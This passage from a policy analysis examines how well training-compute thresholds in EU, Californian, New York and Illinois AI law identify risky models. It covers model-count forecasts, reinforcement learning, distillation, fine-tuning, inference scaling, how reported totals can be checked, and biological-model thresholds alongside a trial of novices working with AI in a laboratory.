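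Sacks's worry about covering ordinary models applies to existing thresholds too, because a fixed number covers more models as computing gets cheaper and companies spend more on it. Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028:

| | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Count in April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
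| Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 165 | 81 |
| 90% interval | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |

The number of models above 10^25 FLOP would rise more than fivefold, and the number above 10^26 about fortyfold. Kumar and Manning expect the number of models added to grow each year. Many of the later models would be well behind the frontier, because a training run that is exceptionally large one year is ordinary a few years later. According to Our World in Data, the compute used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year on average since 2010. At that rate, today's largest run would use about an eightieth of the compute of the largest run three years from now.

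If the counts grew at a steady percentage rate between April 2025 and the median forecasts, about 65 models would be above 10^25 in December 2026 and about 10 would be above 10^26. Public information is consistent with these figures but too incomplete to test them well. The seven models with the highest compute estimates in Epoch AI's data come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. About half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI counts as notable have no compute figure, and many of those without one are the newest leading models.

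The estimates that do exist are often rough. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch AI gives each one a confidence grade. Nine times out of ten, a "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true figure, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. A model with a "likely" estimate of 3 × 10^25 could therefore be below the EU's threshold or well above California's.

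When a developer publishes very little, Epoch AI may estimate how much compute a model used by comparing its benchmark scores with those of other models. This method would overestimate the compute used by a company with unusually good algorithms, which may partly explain why public estimates for Claude were too high. Nesov, for example, had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 models, and after the disclosure considered a figure about a quarter as large.

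Epoch AI warns that its projections probably undercount models as a threshold falls further behind the frontier, because less notable models attract less attention and their developers publish less about them. A regulator with an old threshold would therefore have many more models to supervise, and less public information about the newly covered ones. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds.

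### Who reaches new capabilities first

Better algorithms help large developers as well as small ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper and more efficient training. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer, including those with the most resources, gets more performance from the resources it already has.

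Suppose one company can train models with 10^26 FLOP and another with 10^24, and that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year for both. A new capability that takes 10^26 FLOP is available to the first company immediately and to the second after about 31 months. By then, the first company's 10^26 FLOP achieves what would have taken 10^28 at the start, so it still has a hundredfold lead in effective compute.

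This is a good reply to the claim that algorithmic progress makes compute thresholds useless. If the largest developers tend to reach new capabilities first, a regulator that examines their models will usually see a dangerous capability before it becomes common. Tests on a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would also give some warning of what others could do with 10^25 about 15 months later. Pilz and colleagues therefore want large developers to evaluate their models for new risks and share information about them, and governments to use the delay to prepare for when the same capabilities are widely available.

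The delay can be much shorter than the example suggests. If a company publishes its model's parameters, or somebody steals them, other people get the capability without training anything. Companies also differ in their methods, as DeepSeek-V3 showed. Improvements that work best in large runs, like those Davidson describes, would lengthen the delay.

Another problem with using this argument to defend existing laws is that it concerns the developers with the most resources, whereas the laws count the compute used to train individual models. Anthropic has enormous computing resources and is among the leading developers, as the argument predicts, yet many of its models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement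 learning. The argument therefore supports supervising the companies that spend the most on computing, but only indirectly supports singling out the models with the largest training runs.

### Thresholds that move

A legislature could avoid some of these problems with a threshold that changes over time, as Heim and Koessler recommend. The EU and California have procedures for reviewing their thresholds, but a formula could adjust the number automatically. However, there are good reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it.

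One option is to tie the threshold to the frontier. Erben and colleagues suggest keeping it at a tenth of the largest training run. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that such a threshold would cover 14 to 16 new models a year between 2025 and 2028. That number is manageable, since the European AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, which is more than two for each of a year's new models.

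With GPT-6 Astra as the largest run, the threshold would now be about 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, almost the same as California's fixed figure, and would miss many of the same Claude models. It would also depend on a very uncertain estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute. If the true total were ten times lower or higher, the threshold would be about 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP.

A single company could also change other companies' obligations. If one developer trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^27, and a rival's new model at 5 × 10^26 would be exempt even if it was more capable than any model the law had covered the year before. That exemption is reasonable if the law is meant to watch for new capabilities, but not if it is meant to control a particular danger, such as help with making biological weapons, because the rival's model is just as dangerous after the threshold rises.

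For that second purpose the threshold should fall as methods improve. A formula could divide it each year by the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. Starting at 10^26 FLOP, the result would depend heavily on the rate:

| Years after the start | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Twentyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
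| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

All three rates are within the range Ho and colleagues consider plausible, but after three years the highest and lowest thresholds differ by a factor of about 300. At the twentyfold rate, the threshold would be below 10^23 FLOP, the level the European Commission treats as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all.

A falling threshold would be more predictable than one tied to the frontier, because the legislature could publish the schedule years in advance and developers planning a training run would know which figure applied. But the rules would soon reach very small developers. At the sixfold rate, and with computing also getting cheaper, the cost of a run at the threshold would fall from about $70 million to about $120,000 in three years. University laboratories and hobbyists with some savings could then afford a run that crossed the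 threshold. Duties designed for a handful of rich companies would be unworkable for these developers, and a regulator could not examine them all.

If a dangerous capability becomes that cheap, supervising everyone who trains a model is probably no longer the best protection. This is why Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare defences while the capability is still expensive. A falling threshold could extend that period by a year or two, but enforcing it would become increasingly expensive.

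Revising the threshold by hand once a year seems better than either formula, because a regulator could consider the number of models, recent evaluations and new information about methods. More frequent changes would add little. At the central estimate, a fixed threshold drifts by a factor of six in a year, much less than the 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found, so even a threshold that was right on average every day would be wrong for many models.

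Epoch AI suggests, in an article written with a policy newsletter from Google DeepMind, that updating the threshold periodically could be enough if better pretraining methods were the only change. But developers now obtain much of a model's capability from reinforcement learning and from data that other models generate, and researchers don't yet understand well how much capability a given amount of compute produces at each of these stages. Two models may have the same total compute but a very different split between stages, and no adjustment to the threshold can distinguish them.

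## Computation that a training total misses or miscounts

A legal total of training compute counts every operation equally, although an operation spent on reinforcement learning can add far more capability than one spent on pretraining. The total can also leave out computation, such as that used to train a larger model from which a smaller one learned, or to run a model after release. A developer can therefore make a model more capable while barely changing the total used to determine its legal status.

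### Reinforcement learning and the raw sum

To train a reasoning model, developers have it attempt a problem many times while a program checks the answers. Reinforcement learning then makes the reasoning behind the successful attempts more likely. The model already has most of the knowledge it needs from pretraining, and reinforcement learning teaches it to apply that knowledge over many steps and to notice its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning can achieve a lot with little computation because it concentrates on problems the model gets right only some of the time, while pretraining covers every kind of text, including much that the model already predicts well.

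Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 50% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. o1 scored 77% and 95% at its highest setting. Epoch AI's best guess is that the extra training for o1 took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. At the slope Ho and colleagues found for the Llama models, 10% more pretraining compute would have added only about 0.016 points of general capability, or 1.5% of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

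Some of o1's advantage comes from the extra computation it does for each answer, so the comparison overstates the effect of training. Within a single training run, 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a 2024 mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as its pretraining. But R1-Zero also learned to write longer answers, and mathematics suits this kind of training because a program can check the results.

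When governments chose their thresholds, it made little difference how they weighted post-training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites a 2023 paper by Davidson and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01%. But by 2025, xAI had reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for its model Grok 4.

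Grok 4 also gives reason to doubt that reinforcement learning will continue to produce large gains from little compute. According to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), xAI used roughly 10^26 FLOP on post-training without a significant improvement in performance, though Ord calls this evidence inconclusive. Anthropic's newer disclosure about its Claude models doesn't settle the matter, because the company did not say how much of their compute went to each stage.

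A legislature could give reinforcement learning more weight, but it would struggle to choose the weight. Suppose each reinforcement learning operation counted as ten. A model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining and a tenth as much reinforcement learning would have a raw total of 5.5 × 10^24 and a weighted total of 10^25. If its developer instead used 5 × 10^24 FLOP on each stage, the weighted total would be 5.5 × 10^25. If returns diminish, as they appear to have with Grok 4, that figure would greatly overstate the model's capability. The right weight would depend on how much reinforcement learning the developer had already done, and on which tasks.

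### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a small "student" model is trained to imitate a larger "teacher", so it benefits from the computation that went into training the teacher. Ordinary pretraining uses only the token that came next in the text, whereas a teacher can supply a probability for every possible next token. After the words "the doctor prescribed", for example, the text names one drug, but the teacher's probabilities also indicate how plausible other drugs would have been. The teacher can also generate training material, such as worked solutions to problems.

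DistilBERT, an early distilled model that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Large developers now distil models routinely because small models are cheaper to run. Meta, for instance, used its largest Llama 4 model to train the smaller ones.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related ways of reusing a model can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. Their evidence is mixed. In one set of experiments the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than ordinary ones, while another distilled model used one-fiftieth as much as its teacher, the model it learned from. They suggest either covering every distilled model whose teacher is above the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models. The first option would go too far, since a tiny model for correcting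 spelling on a phone would fall under rules meant for frontier models if its teacher was above the threshold.

New York's original RAISE Act was more careful about which distilled models it covered. It set a $5 million minimum, which would have bought about 7 × 10^24 operations at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price. It also covered only students with "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher's, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed the provision. New York now uses California's definition, which does not mention teacher models.

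Under the European Commission's guidelines, a student model's total need not include the compute that trained its teacher, but it must include the compute the teacher used to generate training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. The total also includes the compute used to generate data that the developer later discarded. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those 10.

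Discarded data can change a model's legal status. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion active parameters writes 2 trillion tokens, and a company trains a student with 30 billion parameters on them:

Teacher's writing: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Student's training: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The total is about 2 × 10^24, well below the EU's threshold. But if the teacher generated ten versions of every passage and the company kept the best, the total would be about 1.6 × 10^25, and the law would presume that this small model has systemic risk. Read literally, the guidelines would let the company avoid this by publishing everything the teacher generated, which would cut the total to 3.6 × 10^23. The Commission made this exception because public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. Few companies would want to give such expensive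 material to their competitors, so the exception is probably not a large loophole yet.

The guidelines are less clear about a company distilling its own model. They treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mention distillation as one technique that makes it hard to say where a model begins and ends. This could give a student the same legal status as its teacher. But the guidelines' annex on counting excludes the teacher's training from the student's total, which suggests they are separate models, since there would be little reason for the exclusion if they were legally one.

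Pistillo and Villalobos also warn that a developer could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student that falls below the threshold. The EU guidelines may already cover this, because they treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". That arguably describes a teacher whose output trains a commercial model. In California, the company would be a frontier developer but would not have to publish a release report on the student, the model people would use.

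### What goes into the total

The European Commission asks providers to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, with several listed exceptions. SB 53 specifies only that the total includes compute used for the original training run and for later modifications.

| Computation | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
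| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher or a reward model | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and exploratory research | Excluded | Not mentioned |

If California counts only the training itself, the student model in the example with discarded data has a total of 3.6 × 10^23 operations under California's rules and about 45 times that under Europe's. Among real models, Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget.

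The EU's exclusion of reward models is harder to justify in terms of capability. A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and more accurate scores make that training more effective. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers credited their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad partly to reward models. Training a reward model can take a lot of computation, but developers don't have to include any of it in the total.

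The reason for excluding exploratory research is more practical. A company would find it very hard to divide years of experiments among the models that those experiments improved. The guidelines limit this exclusion to compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans". They do not explain how to count experiments when an AI agent, rather than a human, learns the lesson and uses it to improve the next training run.

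Providers can estimate the EU total by any method, as long as their best judgement is that the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith might therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The margin is sensible for a forecast. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so a developer cannot lower its total by using lower-precision arithmetic, which chips perform faster.

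In model expansion, a developer copies the parameters of a small trained model into part of a larger one and then trains the larger model, which learns faster because of the copied parameters. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. The experiments used small models, and the 76% came from one that classifies images. The same method saved 39% on one small language model and 60% on another.

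The EU guidelines, which came out later, require a developer that reuses parameters to include the compute that trained them. This prevents a developer from splitting one large training run into two and reporting only the second, but the total still doesn't reflect the compute saved by starting from trained parameters. To account for that saving, Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the EU, or more cautiously to 2 × 10^24.

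A law with one threshold for expansion, another for distillation and a third for everything else would correct for only a few of the many methods behind the 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found among developers. Even a 76% saving reduces compute by a factor of only about four. Regulators would also have to find out which methods each developer had used, so the rule would lose much of the simplicity that made compute attractive.

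### Fine-tuning somebody else's model

Thousands of companies adapt models that others have trained, and a law has to specify when they become responsible for the result. Under the European Commission's indicative rule, a company that modifies another's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original has systemic risk, so does the modified model, and the company has to notify the Commission.

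Suppose a company fine-tunes a model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The limit for the fine-tuning is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company uses 1.5 × 10^25, it is not a provider, although a model trained from scratch with that much compute would be above the EU's threshold. If it uses 2.1 × 10^25, it takes on all the duties for models with systemic risk.

If the original developer has kept its compute secret and the company cannot estimate it, the limit is instead fixed at a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The company in the example would then become a provider at a sixth of the compute that would otherwise make it one.

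The rule also leaves a small gap just below the threshold. If the original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold. But the addition is slightly less than a third of the original compute, so under the indicative rule the second company is not a provider. The first company's own model is still below the threshold, so nobody would have systemic-risk duties for the combined model unless the Commission looked beyond the one-third rule.

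A bigger problem is that a company could improve someone else's model as much as reinforcement learning improved the reasoning models and still stay under the one-third limit. Epoch AI estimates that this training used less than a tenth of the original compute for o1 and about a fifth for R1-Zero. The European Commission could still treat that company as a provider, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That would surprise a company that relied on the figure, since the Commission's *General FAQ* tells companies that they become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass one third.

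Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning towards the threshold only if it adds more than 15% to a model's training compute. They calculate that 14.4% more compute reduces a model's prediction error by 2%, which they consider the smallest detectable improvement. The calculation treats all of the error as removable. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, most of the error comes from the unpredictability of text itself, and for a model of Chinchilla's size 14.4% more compute reduces the error by only about 0.2%. A 2% reduction would take about five times the compute. The 15% limit therefore has little support as a measure of ordinary training, and it would also have missed o1.

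California sets no minimum for the compute used in fine-tuning, so if the original model used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, even a copy fine-tuned for a few dollars is a frontier model. If courts decided to add the original developer's compute to the modifier's own, a hobbyist who fine-tunes an open frontier model and shares it might have to publish a release report. New York copied the wording, and Cooley advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether the law applies to them. The EU's limit may be too high, but it at least distinguishes hobbyists from companies with data centres.

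### Capability that comes after training

A finished model can often do better if it uses more computation on each task. It can reason at greater length before answering, checking intermediate steps and abandoning approaches that fail. It can attempt the same problem many times, or one copy can divide a project among other copies that work in parallel and review one another's results. Software that gives the model tools also helps. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's models much better at programming by connecting them to outside tools and data.

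The gain from repeated attempts is the easiest to calculate. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and a 99% chance in 100. The extra attempts help only if somebody can recognise the right answer. A programmer can run each version of a program and keep the one that works, but someone with 100 business plans has no such test for choosing among them.

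The Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how much inference can raise performance without more training compute. It was rated 5,185 when it used its network to search through possible moves, far above the low 3,000s of the best human players. Ord reports that the same network was rated 3,055 without the search.

Ord argues that scaling up inference compute undermines thresholds based on training compute. In Ord's example, a model is trained with 10^24 FLOP, well below every threshold for systemic-risk or frontier general-purpose models. With 10,000 times more inference compute, it performs like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. This is possible in principle because, by the estimate Ord uses, ten times more inference compute can match the effect of three to ten times more pretraining compute. OpenAI has already shown that its o3 model could use 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning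 model.

The example probably holds only for some tasks. Pistillo and Villalobos, who rely on the same 2023 Epoch AI analysis, find that extra inference can make up for about a hundredfold difference in training compute for most capabilities before the gains level off, and for a factor of 1,000 or more only in mathematics and coding. Better methods may have moved these limits since 2023, but training still determines what extra inference can achieve. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 10,000 tries, while a model that lacks an essential piece of knowledge and can't look it up will fail no matter how many times it tries.

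Cost also limits the use of extra inference compute. If an ordinary answer costs one cent to produce, one that uses 10,000 times the compute costs $100, and a company answering a million questions a day that way would spend $100 million a day. Extra inference is therefore a poor way to give everyone a more capable model, and a company that wanted to avoid regulation would often find it cheaper to train a bigger one. But high running costs reduce widespread use much more than rare, serious misuse. Somebody who needs help with 50 steps of a cyberattack would pay only $5,000.

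Ord doesn't conclude that governments should abandon compute thresholds. Models with the most training can use extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold. This argument is strong if the law is meant to find the leading models, but weaker if it is meant to find every model that can help with a particular attack, because extra inference lets more models below the threshold provide that help.

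Pistillo and Villalobos suggest converting unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the total. This would be hard to administer, because users decide how much inference to buy, often long after the developer has classified the model. If anyone can download the parameters, the developer may never know how much inference users run. Ord raises the possibility of a lower threshold, about 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to use a lot of inference. Reasoning models have led the field since late 2024, so the lower threshold could easily become the usual one for leading models.

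Inference compute is easier to account for when testing a model than when counting its training compute. Evaluators can give a model long reasoning time, many attempts and good tools, and see what it can do. According to Ord, the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models already requires developers to account for inference compute. This makes evaluations more realistic for models already classified as most advanced, but it does not help identify models that haven't been classified.

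### Who can check a reported total

The European Commission gives a formula that outsiders could use to check a developer's figure:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is each chip's top speed in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that speed the chips achieved. Suppose a developer rented 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days. The guidelines use a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second for this chip, so the chips could have done at most about 5.1 × 10^25 operations. At 40% utilisation they would have done 2.1 × 10^25, about twice the EU's threshold, and at 19% they would have done 9.7 × 10^24, just below it.

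The cloud company's bills would show the number of chips and the hours, and Nvidia publishes the speed. Utilisation usually has to come from the developer's own records. Bills can therefore prove that a training run stayed below some ceiling (in this case, 10^26), but not that it exceeded 10^25. They also don't show which operations trained the final model and which went into failed experiments that the EU excludes. Developers that own their chips may have no bills at all.

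A regulator can check a developer's total more thoroughly by asking for two estimates. The 6ND formula uses the number of parameters and tokens, while the hardware formula uses chips and time, so a developer would have to falsify two sets of records consistently to understate its total. An inspector with access to the model can count its parameters, but the number of training tokens is harder to confirm, as is the amount of synthetic data that the developer generated and discarded. If the data came from another company's model, the developer may not know how many parameters that model has, and so cannot calculate the computation used to generate the data. That computation may be the largest part of the developer's total.

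In the EU, a provider must document the assumptions behind its estimate, and the AI Office can demand information about them. California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to report a total. New York's original act would have required yearly independent audits. The amendments removed them but gave the new office in the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, including the power to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements." Cooley notes that California's agency has no similar power. New York's office could presumably use its power to ask for compute figures.

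Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but also requires developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act takes effect in January 2027, but many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditors could compare a developer's training records with what it tells the state. But a developer that wrongly reports 9 × 10^25 operations for its largest model is, by its own count, not covered by the act and has no reason to hire an auditor.

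## Why equal capability does not mean equal risk

A model's risk depends on its users, safeguards and setting as well as its capability. Even with an accurate compute total for every model and a reliable measure of what each one could do, a regulator wouldn't know which models were most likely to cause serious harm.

### Three invented models

The first model translates between 200 languages. Its developer trained it with outdated methods, using 2 × 10^26 operations. It can also summarise documents and answer questions, though badly, so it is general enough to count as a frontier model under California law. Its mistakes are mostly clumsy sentences.

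The second model designs proteins and happens to be very good at designing toxins. A university group trained it with 5 × 10^22 operations, one four-thousandth as many as the first model required.

The third is a capable general-purpose model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the same as the translator, and can help an amateur break into computer networks. Its developer could offer it through a website, where filters would block most requests for such help and staff could close suspicious accounts. Or the developer could publish its weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to download, and users could then remove the safeguards.

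A rough estimate of risk multiplies the number of people who try to misuse a model by the extra chance of success it gives each of them and by the damage a success would do. All the figures here are invented:

| Model | Training compute | Attempts per year | Extra chance of success | Damage per success | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 2 × 10^26 | 100 | 0% | $5 million | $0 |
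| Protein designer | 5 × 10^22 | 10 | 1% | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| General model behind safeguards | 2 × 10^26 | 1,000 | 0.5% | $5 million | $25 million |
| General model with downloadable weights | 2 × 10^26 | 1,000 | 10% | $5 million | $500 million |

Ranking by compute puts the protein designer last, although it has the highest expected damage. It also puts the translator level with both versions of the general model, although one version's expected damage is 20 times the other's. Capability tests would do better, because they could detect the skill with toxins and the skill with computer networks. But they would give both versions the same result, since the model is the same.

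No regulator could reliably fill in such a table for real models, and past experience might not help much. The protein designer's expected harm of $1 billion a year comes from a roughly one-in-ten chance each year of a $10 billion disaster, so people could easily use it for several years without incident and conclude that it was safe.

### Newsom's veto

Governor Newsom raised the problem of models like the protein designer when he vetoed SB 1047, which defined the models it covered by compute and training cost. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. A law that covered only the largest models could therefore give the public a false sense of security.

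Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

The first objection is that the bill covered too few models, and the second is that it burdened harmless uses of those it covered. Both are fair criticisms of a compute threshold, but the first is a weak reason for a veto. If small specialised models are also dangerous, the legislature can pass another law for them, and supervising the large ones is still useful in the meantime. Newsom himself wrote in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

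Transformer made a similar reply the following month. It argued that compute thresholds are meant for "anticipated" risks, which come from dangerous capabilities that models lack today but may soon acquire, and that other harms need other rules.

How well other rules would work depends on whom they restrain. Rules about how people may use AI work well against hospitals and banks, which regulators can find and whose licences they can revoke. Such rules would hardly deter someone who downloads a protein model to make a weapon, since that person already intends to commit a much worse crime. Rules for dangerous specialised models therefore have to apply earlier, to the developer, or later, to the suppliers of whatever else an attacker needs.

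President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the White House science office to set up a framework encouraging companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders (Federal Register, 2023). Agencies that fund life-science research would then have to require their grant recipients to buy from companies that followed it. Screening can catch a dangerous order whether a large model, a small one or no AI helped to design the sequence. But it may miss a new design that resembles nothing on the list of dangerous sequences, and buyers without federal funding could go to a company that did not screen.

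### The biology threshold

For developers, the order set a lower compute threshold. Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure, if they had used "primarily biological sequence data". These data are mainly strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA or the building blocks of proteins. (The European Commission's 10^23 figure is unrelated and serves to identify general-purpose models.)

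The lower threshold was sensible because a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have missed even the largest biology-specific training runs. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, puts those runs at about 10^24 FLOP.

At least one model had already passed the 10^23 FLOP threshold when the order came out. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* describes xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese biotech company BioMap Research. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, so the 6ND estimate puts its training compute at 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the threshold. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

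xTrimoPGLM-100B passed the threshold, which showed that its developers could run 768 A100 chips for more than five months. Their tests also showed that the model was good at ordinary protein science. It did better than a smaller model from Meta on most tasks and showed promise at designing proteins that would fold into valid shapes. Neither the threshold nor these tests established whether it could help anyone make a weapon. To address this gap, the order required companies to report the results of their safety tests, but the US government had little power over developers in China.

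The threshold could flag the wrong version of a model, as ESM3, a family of protein models from EvolutionaryScale, shows. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) report a training total of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, more than ten times the biology threshold. They attribute this total, almost certainly by mistake, to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and can be downloaded by anyone. One pass through the 771 billion tokens of training data would take that version about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so it would have needed about 165 passes to reach the reported total. The largest version, with 98 billion parameters, would have needed only two or three.

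If the figure belongs to the largest version, the smallest was probably well below 10^23. The threshold would have covered the largest version, which people can use only through the company's filtered service, but missed the smallest, whose weights the company has released and cannot take back. The smallest version is presumably less capable, and Epoch AI notes that its developers removed some sequences from viruses and other pathogens from its training data. But users who have a model's weights can train it on the missing data and restore the lost ability.

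The word "primarily" left another gap, for models trained on biological data mixed with a larger amount of other data. Galactica, a language model trained with more than 10^23 operations, learned from some biological data but mostly from text, so it probably fell outside the rule. Epoch AI points out that a general model trained with 10^25 operations could learn from all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences without passing either of the order's thresholds.

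Compute may also be a worse proxy in biology than for language models. Epoch AI finds that progress in biology models seems to depend more on the quality and availability of data, and suggests that compute may matter even less for misuse. It also reports that the best protein language models use about ten times as much compute as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. As compute rises, protein language models would therefore cross a threshold first, whether or not they were more dangerous.

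The biology threshold lost its legal force when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU has no equivalent. Annex XIII of the AI Act mentions biological sequences, but the Commission can designate only general-purpose models as posing systemic risk, and its guidelines use the ability to generate language as an indicator that a model is general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3.

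### A trial with 153 novices

A model that knows a lot of biology may still not help an amateur much. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading language models (77 people).

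Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a kind of virus not known to cause disease. They received safety training, but nobody taught them how to use the equipment or told them which materials they needed. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they could help without those safeguards. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

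The main measure was how many people completed three central tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so AI made no significant difference. It may have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

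Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which runs from a small disadvantage to more than a doubling. So few people succeeded that the trial was too small to give a more precise estimate. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is good evidence that these models did not turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

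### Why high scores may not lead to harm

Leading models have outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks. But experts write the questions in those benchmarks, using the correct technical terms and including the relevant facts. A novice has to work out what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, and then carry out the instructions by hand.

In the trial, the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. People with AI ordered their first materials sooner than those without it but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because some laboratory techniques are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading.

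An attack also has many steps, and a model may help with only some of them. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, the first of which is forming the intention, and judge that ESM3 could make four of the others easier. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of completing each of the six steps after the first. The chance of completing all six is about 0.07%. If a model doubles the chance at four steps, the overall chance rises sixteenfold, to about 1.2%. But if the attacker cannot complete one of the remaining two, such as obtaining materials, the model's help makes no difference. The trial did not include that obstacle, because it provided the laboratory and everything in it.

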